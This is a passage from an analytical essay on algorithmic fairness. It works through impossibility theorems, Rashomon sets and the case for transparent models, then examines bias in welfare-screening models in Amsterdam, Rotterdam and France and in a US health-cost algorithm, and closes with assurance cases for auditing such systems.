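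Chouldechova also translates these rates into penalties. If every flag in the benefits office suspended payments for eight weeks, a correctly paid claimant would lose an average of 1.33 weeks of payments in group A and 0.5 weeks in group B. If a flag instead brought extra help, the same error rates would favour group A. She writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

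Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30 per cent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
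- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have it get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let u be the average score of people with the outcome and v the average score of people without it, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. With base rates of 40 and 20 per cent,

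0.4u + 0.6v = 0.4
0.2u + 0.8v = 0.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives u − v = 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, u must be 1 and v must be 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof applies however the scores are computed, so it covers points tables, neural networks and judges. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can all hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

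A gain on one measure does not have to make another worse, though people often read the theorem that way. Suppose better records raise the office's precision and recall to 90 per cent in both groups. The false positive rates fall to 6.7 and 2.5 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks from 10.4 to 4.2 percentage points. Both groups are then better off on all three measures. The theorem rules out a gap of zero on every measure, but a model far from that limit can still improve on several at once.

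The result also depends on whether the base rates come from the true labels or the recorded ones. In World 1, the true rates are 50 per cent in both groups, so measures based on the true labels need not conflict. The conflict appears only in measures based on the mislabelled records.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) offers another way to equalize both error rates and precision across two groups when people can influence the outcome. In its proof, decision rules are first chosen to give both groups the same error rates, and the rewards for one group are then adjusted until the outcome is equally common in both, which makes precision equal too. This requires an authority that is allowed to reward the groups differently, which many people would consider unfair in itself, and it would not help with a disease that patients cannot avoid.

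*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria in an audit and still violate some other criterion. For example, suppose that everyone in group A had two changes of income, while half of group B had none and half had four. The averages are equal, but half of group B had more than three changes and nobody in group A did. The theorem does not show that the violated criterion matters to anyone. The paper also finds that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest possible remaining difference, so a longer checklist still has some value.

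### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Suppose the benefits office has two columns for the number of times a claimant's income changed, one from the tax authority (x1) and one from its own files (x2), and that they always agree. The best model adds 2 points per change. All of these formulas give every claimant the same score:

| Formula | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|
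| 2x1 + 0x2 | Only the tax record matters |
| 1x1 + 1x2 | Both records matter equally |
| 0x1 + 2x2 | Only the office's record matters |
| 5x1 − 3x2 | Changes in the office's record lower the risk |

If the columns differ for 1 per cent of claimants, the formulas disagree only about those claimants, and test data may not show which formula is better. The choice then depends on the training method. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours the equal split. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights rules out the last formula but does not distinguish among the first three. When one of two overlapping features is race, as in the Florida data, the way the weight is split between them determines whether the model appears to use race.

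The Rashomon set is the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one. Its members can disagree about many individuals. Two models that are each wrong about 10 per cent of people can disagree about up to 20 per cent, if they make their mistakes on different people.

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, calculated how differently such models can treat two groups. They used points tables and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. One of their data sets is used to predict which credit-card customers in Taiwan will miss a payment. The tolerance in the table below is the extra error allowed, as a share of the gap between the best model's error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome.

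| Type of model | Tolerance | Most unfavourable to women | Most unfavourable to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table, up to 15 weights | 1% | Women flagged 16.0 points more often | Men flagged 5.9 points more often |
| Points table, up to 9 weights | 5% | Women flagged 9.8 points more often | Women flagged 1.7 points more often |
| Decision diagram, up to 7 nodes | 1% | Women flagged 27.9 points more often | Men flagged 19.3 points more often |
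| Decision diagram, up to 4 nodes | 1% | Women flagged 27.2 points more often | Men flagged 18.1 points more often |

A developer could therefore choose between readable models that are almost equally accurate but treat women in opposite ways. These figures probably exaggerate how much choice a developer would have with a large data set, because they come from training samples of only 500 people, and a small sample leaves more models with roughly the same accuracy. They are also averages over five samples that varied a lot.

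That variation weakens Langlade and colleagues' conclusion that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" for points tables with at most nine weights and a tolerance of 10 per cent. Across the five samples, even the table least favourable to men flagged women 0.9 percentage points more often on average. But the standard deviation was 10.8 percentage points, so in at least one sample, some table must have flagged men more often.

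Reporting the whole range is a good answer to the multiplicity argument. In the invented example, the separate weights are arbitrary, but their sum is 2 in every formula, so "each change of income adds 2 points" is a stable explanation. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to map many near-optimal additive models at once. A user can see how much a feature's importance varies across these models, check whether a sudden jump in a curve persists, or pick a model whose curve never falls. If race has a large effect in every good model, an auditor can be more confident that the pattern is in the data, but the mislabelled records in World 1 would also produce a large effect in every good model.

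### Simple models and disadvantaged groups

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, simplifying a decision rule harms disadvantaged groups, although many people expect simple rules to be fairer because everybody can inspect them. In the paper's setting, an institution admits applicants in order of a score. Each applicant has a true merit that depends on their features and not on their group, and the ratio of disadvantaged to advantaged applicants falls at each higher level of merit. The other main assumption is that no two different sets of applicants have the same average merit by coincidence.

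In their definition, a simple model groups people into cells by their values on some features and ignores the rest. It gives everyone in a cell the same score, the cell's true average merit, and at least one cell contains people of different merit. A shallow decision tree fits this definition. The table shows an invented example with 200 college applicants.

| Grades | Essay | True merit | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
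|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| High | Weak | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Low | Strong | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Low | Weak | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Suppose the college stops reading essays and ranks applicants by grades alone. The 100 applicants with high grades all get a score of 78, and 20 per cent of them are disadvantaged. If the college fills 50 places by lottery among these applicants, the admitted class should have an average merit of 78, and 20 per cent of its members should be disadvantaged.

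By the first theorem, there is always another rule that is at least as good on both counts for every number of places, and better on both for some number. In this example, the college could first admit the ten disadvantaged applicants with high grades and strong essays, then hold the lottery for the remaining places. With 50 places, average merit rises to 79.3 and the disadvantaged share to 29 per cent. With 100 or more places, the two rules admit the same people.

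The better rule uses group membership, which the law may forbid. It admits a disadvantaged applicant ahead of an advantaged one with identical grades and an equally strong essay. If the college had 70 places and instead ranked everyone by true merit, the average merit of those admitted would be 90, but only 14 per cent of them would be disadvantaged, fewer than under the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with their own example. The theorem therefore does not imply that replacing a readable model with a complex one that ignores group membership would help the disadvantaged group.

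Their second theorem concerns incentives. Among applicants with high grades, average merit is 80 in the advantaged group and 70 in the disadvantaged group, because fewer disadvantaged applicants wrote strong essays. A college that wants the best students but no longer reads essays therefore has a reason to prefer advantaged applicants. With 80 places, preferring them would raise average merit from 78 to 80 and reduce the disadvantaged share from 20 per cent to zero. A college that read the essays would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group.

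Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment that fits this pattern. After some American localities banned employers from asking about criminal records, racial disparities in interview invitations increased significantly.

Group membership can even be the most informative feature for a model that may use only one. In another of their examples, an applicant is qualified if at least two of three tests are positive. Suppose each test is positive for 90 per cent of the advantaged group and 10 per cent of the disadvantaged group. Of the applicants who pass any one test, 91 per cent are qualified, compared with 97 per cent of all applicants in the advantaged group. A very sparse model trained for accuracy would therefore use group membership, although membership has no effect on qualification once the test results are known.

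The assumption about disadvantage is stronger than it may look. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a counterexample in which the advantaged group has higher average merit (0.182 against 0.174), but the other group is better represented at the very top. In this example, one simple model cannot be improved on both counts, and using group membership helps the group with the lower average.

Modern additive models mostly fall outside these theorems. An EBM adds up contributions instead of giving each cell its true average, and with dozens of features it may give nearly every person a different score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models, which also add up contributions.

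The general version of their first theorem covers any model, readable or not, that ignores group membership, puts people of different merit together and gives each such set its true average. A neural network that never received the essays would face the same problem, even if its predictions were as good as the remaining data allowed. The theorems are therefore better understood as a warning about discarding relevant information than as an argument against transparency.

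For additive models and decision diagrams, the loss from simplicity has to be measured. *SoK* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, notes that requiring a model to be interpretable can only reduce the number of models to choose from. How much this matters depends on the type of model. In the credit-card data, limiting the points tables to nine weights removed most of the range of treatment, whereas cutting the decision diagrams from seven nodes to four hardly changed it.

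### What remains of the case for transparent models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of opaque ones with separate explanations. None of these arguments weakens her central claim that a transparent model's explanation is the actual calculation. Two formulas may explain the same scores differently, but each describes its own calculation exactly.

Rudin's claim that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones also holds up, at least for tables with meaningful features. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well, and an additive model won a prize. The reason, she suggests, is that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably readable. This argument is plausible but unproven, and it relies on the same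 multiplicity of models that makes explanations partly arbitrary. Rudin welcomes the multiplicity because it gives experts more models to choose from, but an auditor who receives only the finished model cannot tell what the alternatives were or why the developer rejected them.

Rudin also writes that bias is much easier to "detect and debate" in a readable model. This is true when the model uses a protected attribute openly. One of Langlade and colleagues' points tables for credit cards adds 2 points towards a predicted default if the person is female. Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS, in the version she prints, predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, but for women of that age only if they have more than three past offences. Anyone can object to either rule without knowing statistics. Her claim is much weaker for proxies, which a reader can measure only with data on group membership,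 and it fails when the bias comes from wrong labels.

A neural network had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. She goes too far in writing that this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. In the pneumonia project, the readable rules exposed the asthma effect but missed similar ones.

Rudin's practical arguments hold up well. If each of COMPAS's 130-odd inputs has an independent 1 per cent chance of being entered wrongly, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. With three inputs, the figure is 3 per cent. A judge with a readable model can also see what it omits. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

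Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be. Neither rule would settle whether a system is fair, because Chouldechova's identity applies to the three-rule model as much as to COMPAS.

The weaker rule would be more useful if organisations also had to report how much the gaps between groups vary among readable models of similar accuracy. A court or a benefits office could then see whether a model with smaller gaps was available with little loss of accuracy. This reporting would add to the work of organisations that may already struggle to build readable models. Rudin concedes that these models take more computation and expertise to build and that many organisations lack suitable analysts, and the *SoK* review describes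 finding the best readable model under a fairness constraint as computationally challenging.

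## Deployed systems: bias in welfare and health-care models

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built a transparent model to select welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias, corrected the training data and tested it again. Most experiments study these steps separately. The corrected model passed, but in a live pilot it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners, and the city abandoned it. Outsiders have documented biases in models that Rotterdam, the French family benefits agency and American hospitals have used to select people. Reading a model, or just the list of its inputs, exposed bias where the system explicitly used characteristics such as language or disability. People found the other biases by comparing results between groups or looking at evidence the model had never received.

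### Smart Check's features and labels

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who choose which welfare applications go to the investigations department. If an application was flagged, investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home, and her payments could arrive late, but the flag did not reject her application. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

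The city chose an EBM, the additive model built from many small trees, so that people could see how it calculated a score. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code, counted 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None recorded an applicant's gender, nationality or age, and the developers also tried to keep out proxies such as postcodes. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to investigators.

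The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the labels recorded what city employees had concluded about each person. The city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. The records were also unrepresentative of the city's welfare population. More than 50 per cent were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of that population.

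That gap changes what a score of 0.56 means. Suppose that exactly half the training records were positive, that 7 per cent of new applications truly warrant investigation, and that they otherwise resemble the training records. The odds implied by every score are then too high and must be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. For a score of 0.56, this lowers the odds from 1.27 to 0.096, a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only people whose applications had at least a 56 per cent chance of warranting investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

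Nobody knows the true share of applications that warrant investigation, so these numbers show only how large the problem could be. The problem is hard to see in the model because, with these numbers, the whole correction is to subtract 2.6 from the baseline on the log-odds scale, which leaves the shapes of all 15 curves unchanged.

### Testing the model and the caseworkers

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

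Unusually, the city put its caseworkers through the same test. They had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

Lighthouse Reports published the following figures for the original model. The last two rows are derived from the others.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
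| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Recall | 59.2% | 44.4% |

Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 53.04, including 17.68 wrongly. Those 17.68 were 43.88 per cent of the applicants who did not warrant investigation, so that group numbered 17.68/0.4388 = 40.3, and the other 59.7 did warrant it. The model correctly flagged 53.04 − 17.68 = 35.36 of the 59.7, a recall of 59.2 per cent. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 13.70, or 25.86 per cent of those who did not warrant investigation. That group therefore numbered 13.70/0.2586 = 53.0, which gives a base rate of 47.0 per cent. The model correctly flagged 20.88 of the 47.0 who warranted investigation, a recall of 44.4 per cent.

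The derived figures suggest that the model did not perform well for either group. It classified 58.0 per cent of non-Dutch applicants correctly, whereas flagging all of them would have been correct for 59.7 per cent. It classified 60.2 per cent of Dutch applicants correctly, compared with 53.0 per cent for flagging none of them.

They also help to locate the disparity. Chouldechova's identity gives a group's false positive rate from its base rate, precision and recall. If the model had had the same precision and recall for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, the non-Dutch false positive rate would have been 43.1 per cent instead of 43.9. The difference in recorded base rates therefore accounts for almost the whole gap, and those rates are only as reliable as the people who recorded them. The true rates would be equal if investigators had wrongly recorded a problem for about 24 per cent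 of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. That is a high error rate, and the caseworkers' tendency to wrongly flag Dutch nationals is some evidence against it. But the labels also determine which of the caseworkers' flags count as wrong, so only an independent recheck of old files could show whether investigators made that many errors.

### The city's definition of fairness

The model was biased against Dutch people when measured by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city rejected this measure, which it considered too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. It decided to equalise wrongly flagged people as a share of each whole group (the second row of the table), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

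The measure's denominator includes people who do warrant investigation, so equalising it across groups can leave blameless people in a group with a high base rate more likely to be flagged than those in other groups. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch share of wrong flags to the Dutch figure of 13.70 per cent without any change in the base rates. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34 per cent chance (13.70/40.3) of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch one.

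### Reweighting the records

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training records. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applicants.

In an invented example, the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled worthy. The 40 Western applicants with the label and the 40 non-Western applicants without it each get a weight of 1.25, and everyone else gets a weight of 0.83. Each of the four subgroups then has a total weight of about 50, so the weighted rate of worthy labels is 50 per cent for both Western and non-Western applicants. Features that act as proxies for nationality therefore do little to help the model predict the label.

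This procedure removes the recorded difference between the groups, whether that difference came from prejudiced investigators, from how they chose whom to investigate, or from applicants' actual mistakes. It doesn't identify any wrong labels. No one had to read the EBM's curves to apply it, and it would have worked the same way on an opaque model.

The correction succeeded on the city's own measure: the shares of wrongly flagged people became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap between parents and other applicants, which was already unfavourable to full-time parents. The city had not checked for bias by parenthood. Lighthouse Reports calls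 such side effects mathematically guaranteed, but this overstates what the theorems about conflicting measures of fairness prove.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the old procedure had, although it was meant to send fewer.

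The sources disagree on how well the model performed otherwise. Lighthouse Reports found that the model's flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither judgement of performance is reliable, because Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so any comparison would be with caseworkers who had screened different applicants at a different time.

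In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. The work went back to caseworkers, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning it to them was also a decision. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

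### Possible causes of the reversal

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the excess of positive records in the training data. A low threshold explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why the extra mistakes fell on women and Dutch nationals, unless many of them had scores just above the threshold of 0.56.

Overcorrection is the obvious explanation for the reversal in nationality bias. The city chose its weights from past records, and weights that balance one set of applicants may overcorrect on another. But the bias between men and women also reversed, and the city had not corrected for sex. The reweighting could still have contributed, as it did to the worse results for parents, because it altered the curves of features that differ between the sexes.

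The difference may also have come from the people judging the flags rather than from the model. In the earlier test, experts decided which flags were wrong, knowing their decisions had no consequences, whereas enforcement staff decided live cases in the pilot. Women and Dutch nationals received more wrong flags in the pilot, as they had under the caseworkers' old procedure. Both procedures would show this pattern if enforcement staff cleared flagged women and Dutch nationals more readily than others, regardless of how the flags were produced. This is speculation, but the city could have tested it by having two people judge the same files without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality.

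Chance is also a plausible explanation for the gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. If the model instead wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men and 24.4 per cent of the women, the probability would be about one in 30. The "inconclusive" verdict is therefore easier to defend than it may sound.

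In 2020, Joosje Goedhart, a master's student who did her research at the City of Amsterdam, concluded that formulas for making an algorithm fairer do not always work. She also found that the loss of predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data (de Ree, *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*).

### What the journalists could and could not check

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the journalists received total counts of right and wrong flags. The counts covered eight ways of dividing the applicants, on the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting.

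This allowed far more scrutiny than most public systems get, but the journalists had to trust the totals because they could not verify them. They saw no sign of manipulation. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall picture was the same.

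Each division used only one characteristic, so the totals cannot show how the model treated, for example, women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave such women worse off, and that correcting this might leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off, with each smaller group harder to check than the last.

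### The welfare recipients' objection

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard about Smart Check in late 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also objected that the public had no democratic control over such algorithms, and neither objection had much to do with error rates.

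One of the council's complaints did concern the model's variables, which then included year of birth. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and the developers removed age and some other variables. This is the project's clearest case of people finding a fault by looking at how the model worked, but they needed only the list of inputs, which the owner of an opaque model could also publish.

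The city went ahead despite the council's main advice. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. That seems an unfair response to an argument about proportionality, which would hold even if Smart Check had made equally few mistakes in every group. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. He was questioning the model's purpose, which could not be assessed by testing its outputs.

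The public entry for *Researchworthiness* in the official Algorithm Register still states that the model treats groups more equally than the old procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics. That finding comes from tests done before the pilot, and the same page lists the system as out of use.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam's model was far harder to interpret. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. The final version was a gradient boosting machine with 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A tree could apply up to nine tests in a row, so the effect of one feature depended on many others. The 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

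Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting hold of the system. Rotterdam provided the source code, the list of variables and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the source code of the web page with the charts contained the actual records, without names or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident.

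With the model and the records, the journalists could run two kinds of test. The first compared women's and men's scores in the real data. For the second, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, changing nothing else, and scored both. Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's in the first test and almost 0.02 higher in the second. In the real data, other features that differ between women and men had offset about half of the model's direct penalty for being a woman.

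The language features had a larger effect. When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they gave everyone good Dutch. A migrant mother, a profile that combined several traits, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. These tests show the effect of changing one entry while holding the rest constant, which a reader could see directly in a points table. Some of the altered records may describe very unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child, but tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

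The journalists also found faults in the training data. Age was the most important feature in the model, but only 52 records, fewer than 1 in 200, belonged to recipients under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880. A language code of "0", which Rotterdam could not explain, was associated with higher scores. Some records came from random checks, and others from anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the training records included a finding of wrongdoing, compared with 21 per cent in the random checks.

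People outside the city did not have the labels, so they could not calculate false positive or false discovery rates, or tell whether the groups with high scores had broken the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than random selection. If 21 per cent of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, about 32 per cent of those the model selected would have done so, and around two in three investigations would have found no violation.

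Rotterdam suspended the system in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings, although news stories often credit them with ending it. The city says its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. Its Court of Audit had also identified fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to discrimination, and by 2021 members of the national parliament were asking ministers about the audit (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The list of inputs was enough to raise suspicion of discrimination. The journalists' tests then measured the size of the effect and showed how traits combined.

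### France's readable score

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, has used a simple formula for years. According to Couturier's written question to the French government, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the older version added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the sum into a risk score from 0 to 1. If the conversion was logistic, as is usual, the largest coefficient multiplied a household's odds by e^0.89, or about 2.4, which would raise an estimated risk of 18 per cent to 35 per cent.

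Anyone who reads such a formula can see who gets a higher score. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, lists low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits among the factors that raised the score. The group published a critical report on the algorithm in November 2023. In October 2024, it and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, and ten more have since joined them. CNAF had told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

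In January 2026 CNAF put a new model into use and published its source code. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (CNAF, 2026) describes a logistic regression, chosen partly because people can read it. Its main version has 17 variables. The developers left out sex, nationality, address and records of how people contact the agency. They kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayment. They considered including disability benefits on that basis, but statistical selection then dropped them.

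The training data are clearly better than the Dutch ones. They come from 12,000 files that the agency chose at random and checked, so they don't reflect inspectors' earlier choices about whom to suspect. The model predicts whether the agency has paid at least €600 too much over at least six months, as it had in 18 per cent of these files. The agency also leaves the model unchanged for several years, so the model's selections don't feed back into it.

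But random selection cannot make the outcome neutral. The published description shows that receiving the minimum income benefit still raises the score and that an income above one and a half times the minimum wage lowers it. These effects may well be accurate, because means-tested benefits depend on complicated declarations, which offer more chances for mistakes. An accurate model would then still send inspectors mainly to poor households. Better data cannot resolve an objection to a real pattern, and the same problem arose in Suresh and Guttag's example of an image search for chief executives.

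The agency also designed the model to detect overpayments, not underpayments, although underpayments make up a quarter of the sums that checks correct. CNAF defended this choice to its ethics committee in October 2025 on the ground that 90 per cent of underpayments are corrected over time without such checks, compared with 40 per cent of overpayments. Those figures justify the choice if the aim is to recover the most money, but they may not justify it for households whose underpayments are among the 10 per cent that would remain uncorrected.

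At the same meeting, the agency said that removing sex and nationality supported its claim of no direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts a group at a disadvantage, is harder to rule out. The following month, CNAF's committee discussed why certain groups were over-represented among the new model's high scores. The plaintiffs obtained an internal study from 2025 that, according to La Quadrature du Net, recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The study covered both the old and new models, according to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026). In October 2025, the French ombudsperson also gave the court an opinion that, by the plaintiffs' account, confirmed serious discrimination.

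The plaintiffs are not neutral, but the committee's minutes support at least their claim of over-representation. Its legality depends on whether the agency can justify it. The plaintiffs expected a hearing in spring 2026 and want the case to go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Health costs and health needs

The commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied chose patients for extra help by their predicted costs, which was also a questionable target. It did not use race as an input. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual ones would have found the algorithm fair.

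The researchers found the bias because they had the patients' medical records as well as their scores. They counted chronic conditions and examined measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the score where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Spending on Black patients was lower partly because they had more difficulty getting care.

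They then trained new models on the same features with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer repeated the main analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. A target that combined cost with health reduced it by 84 per cent.

A transparent version of the algorithm would probably have had unremarkable curves. High spending last year would raise predicted spending for next year, as it should. The name of the target alone might have raised suspicion, since it showed that a programme for sick people selected them by cost. But showing that this target harmed Black patients, and by how much, required a separate measure of health. Even that measure is imperfect, because if doctors diagnose a smaller share of Black patients' illnesses,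 the true gap in health was larger than the measured one.

Checks for bias are not yet routine. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025) reviewed 35 Dutch studies that applied machine learning to public health and found widespread gaps in how researchers identified, discussed and reported algorithmic bias.

### What exposed each bias

| System and bias | Type of model | What exposed the bias |
|---|---|---|
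| Amsterdam: nationality, sex, parenthood | Transparent (EBM) | Testing outputs: wrong flags counted by group |
| Amsterdam, early version: age | Transparent (EBM) | Reading the list of inputs |
| Rotterdam: language, sex, parenthood | Opaque (500 trees) | Reading the list of inputs, then testing outputs with altered records |
| France: poverty, disability | Transparent (weighted sum) | Reading the factors that raise the score, then an internal study of both models |
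| American hospitals: race | Proprietary | Evidence from outside the data: patients' actual health |

The categories overlap a little, because Amsterdam's tests also used new evidence from experts who re-investigated the flagged applications. Without those findings, the city could have counted the flagged applications but not the ones flagged wrongly. The outsiders who examined Rotterdam's model had no such findings, so they could only measure differences in scores.

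The table cannot show how often each method works, because it includes only systems where someone found bias. The EBM may still have been useful in Amsterdam. A readable model with 15 features may have made officials more willing to open the project to outsiders, and the journalists could work out how a hypothetical applicant would score. But whether a model is readable does not determine who gets to see it. Rotterdam eventually handed over an opaque model, while France kept a readable formula secret for years. La Quadrature du Net asked in January 2026 for the version that the agency had just retired, and was still waiting for an answer the following month.

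## Audit practice and law: what assurance needs besides a transparent model

The evidence against the Dutch and French systems was scattered across lists of inputs, rechecked applications and committee minutes. An assurance case gathers such evidence into one argument, so readers can see which claims have support and which nobody has tested. For a model that screens benefit claims, a readable formula settles perhaps two of the seven claims the argument needs. The law requires evidence for some of the others, but the main European duties do not apply until December 2027.

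### How an assurance case works

Engineers use assurance cases to argue that something dangerous, such as a railway signalling system, is safe enough to operate. The author states a top claim and the conditions under which it should hold. She divides it into narrower claims until a test result, a document or an inspection can support each one, and explains why the narrower claims together establish the top one. A critic can then identify a specific flaw, such as weak evidence for a claim, or an essential claim that is missing even though all the evidence is sound.

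Burr and Leslie's *Ethical assurance* (2022) extends this method from safety to ethical goals such as fairness. The paper proposes that teams build the argument while they design, develop and deploy a system, instead of writing it up afterwards. Starting early matters because some objections, like the welfare recipients' objection to Smart Check, concern a purpose that officials choose before anyone trains a model. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't establish that teams who build such arguments produce fairer systems.

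LOTI's *More than a checklist exercise* describes an open platform where teams can publish their assurance cases. Publication is a useful safeguard because the people who write a case usually want the system approved and may not look hard for missing claims.

### A short case for a benefits office

Suppose the invented benefits office wants to support this top claim: "Using this model to choose which claims to investigate treats our claimants acceptably." The office would first state which version of the model it means, whom the model scores and what happens to people after it flags them. It would then need at least the following.

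| Claim | Support from a transparent model | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score uses only the listed features, in the way the office describes | Full | A check that this is the version in use |
| The office can show how any claimant's score arose | Full | The claimant's record as the model received it |
| The labels record real overpayments | None | Fresh checks of randomly chosen files |
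| Wrong flags fall acceptably on each group | None | Checked outcomes, group membership and a reason for the chosen measure |
| The investigations are proportionate to their aim | Little | The money at stake, the burden on claimants and the alternatives |
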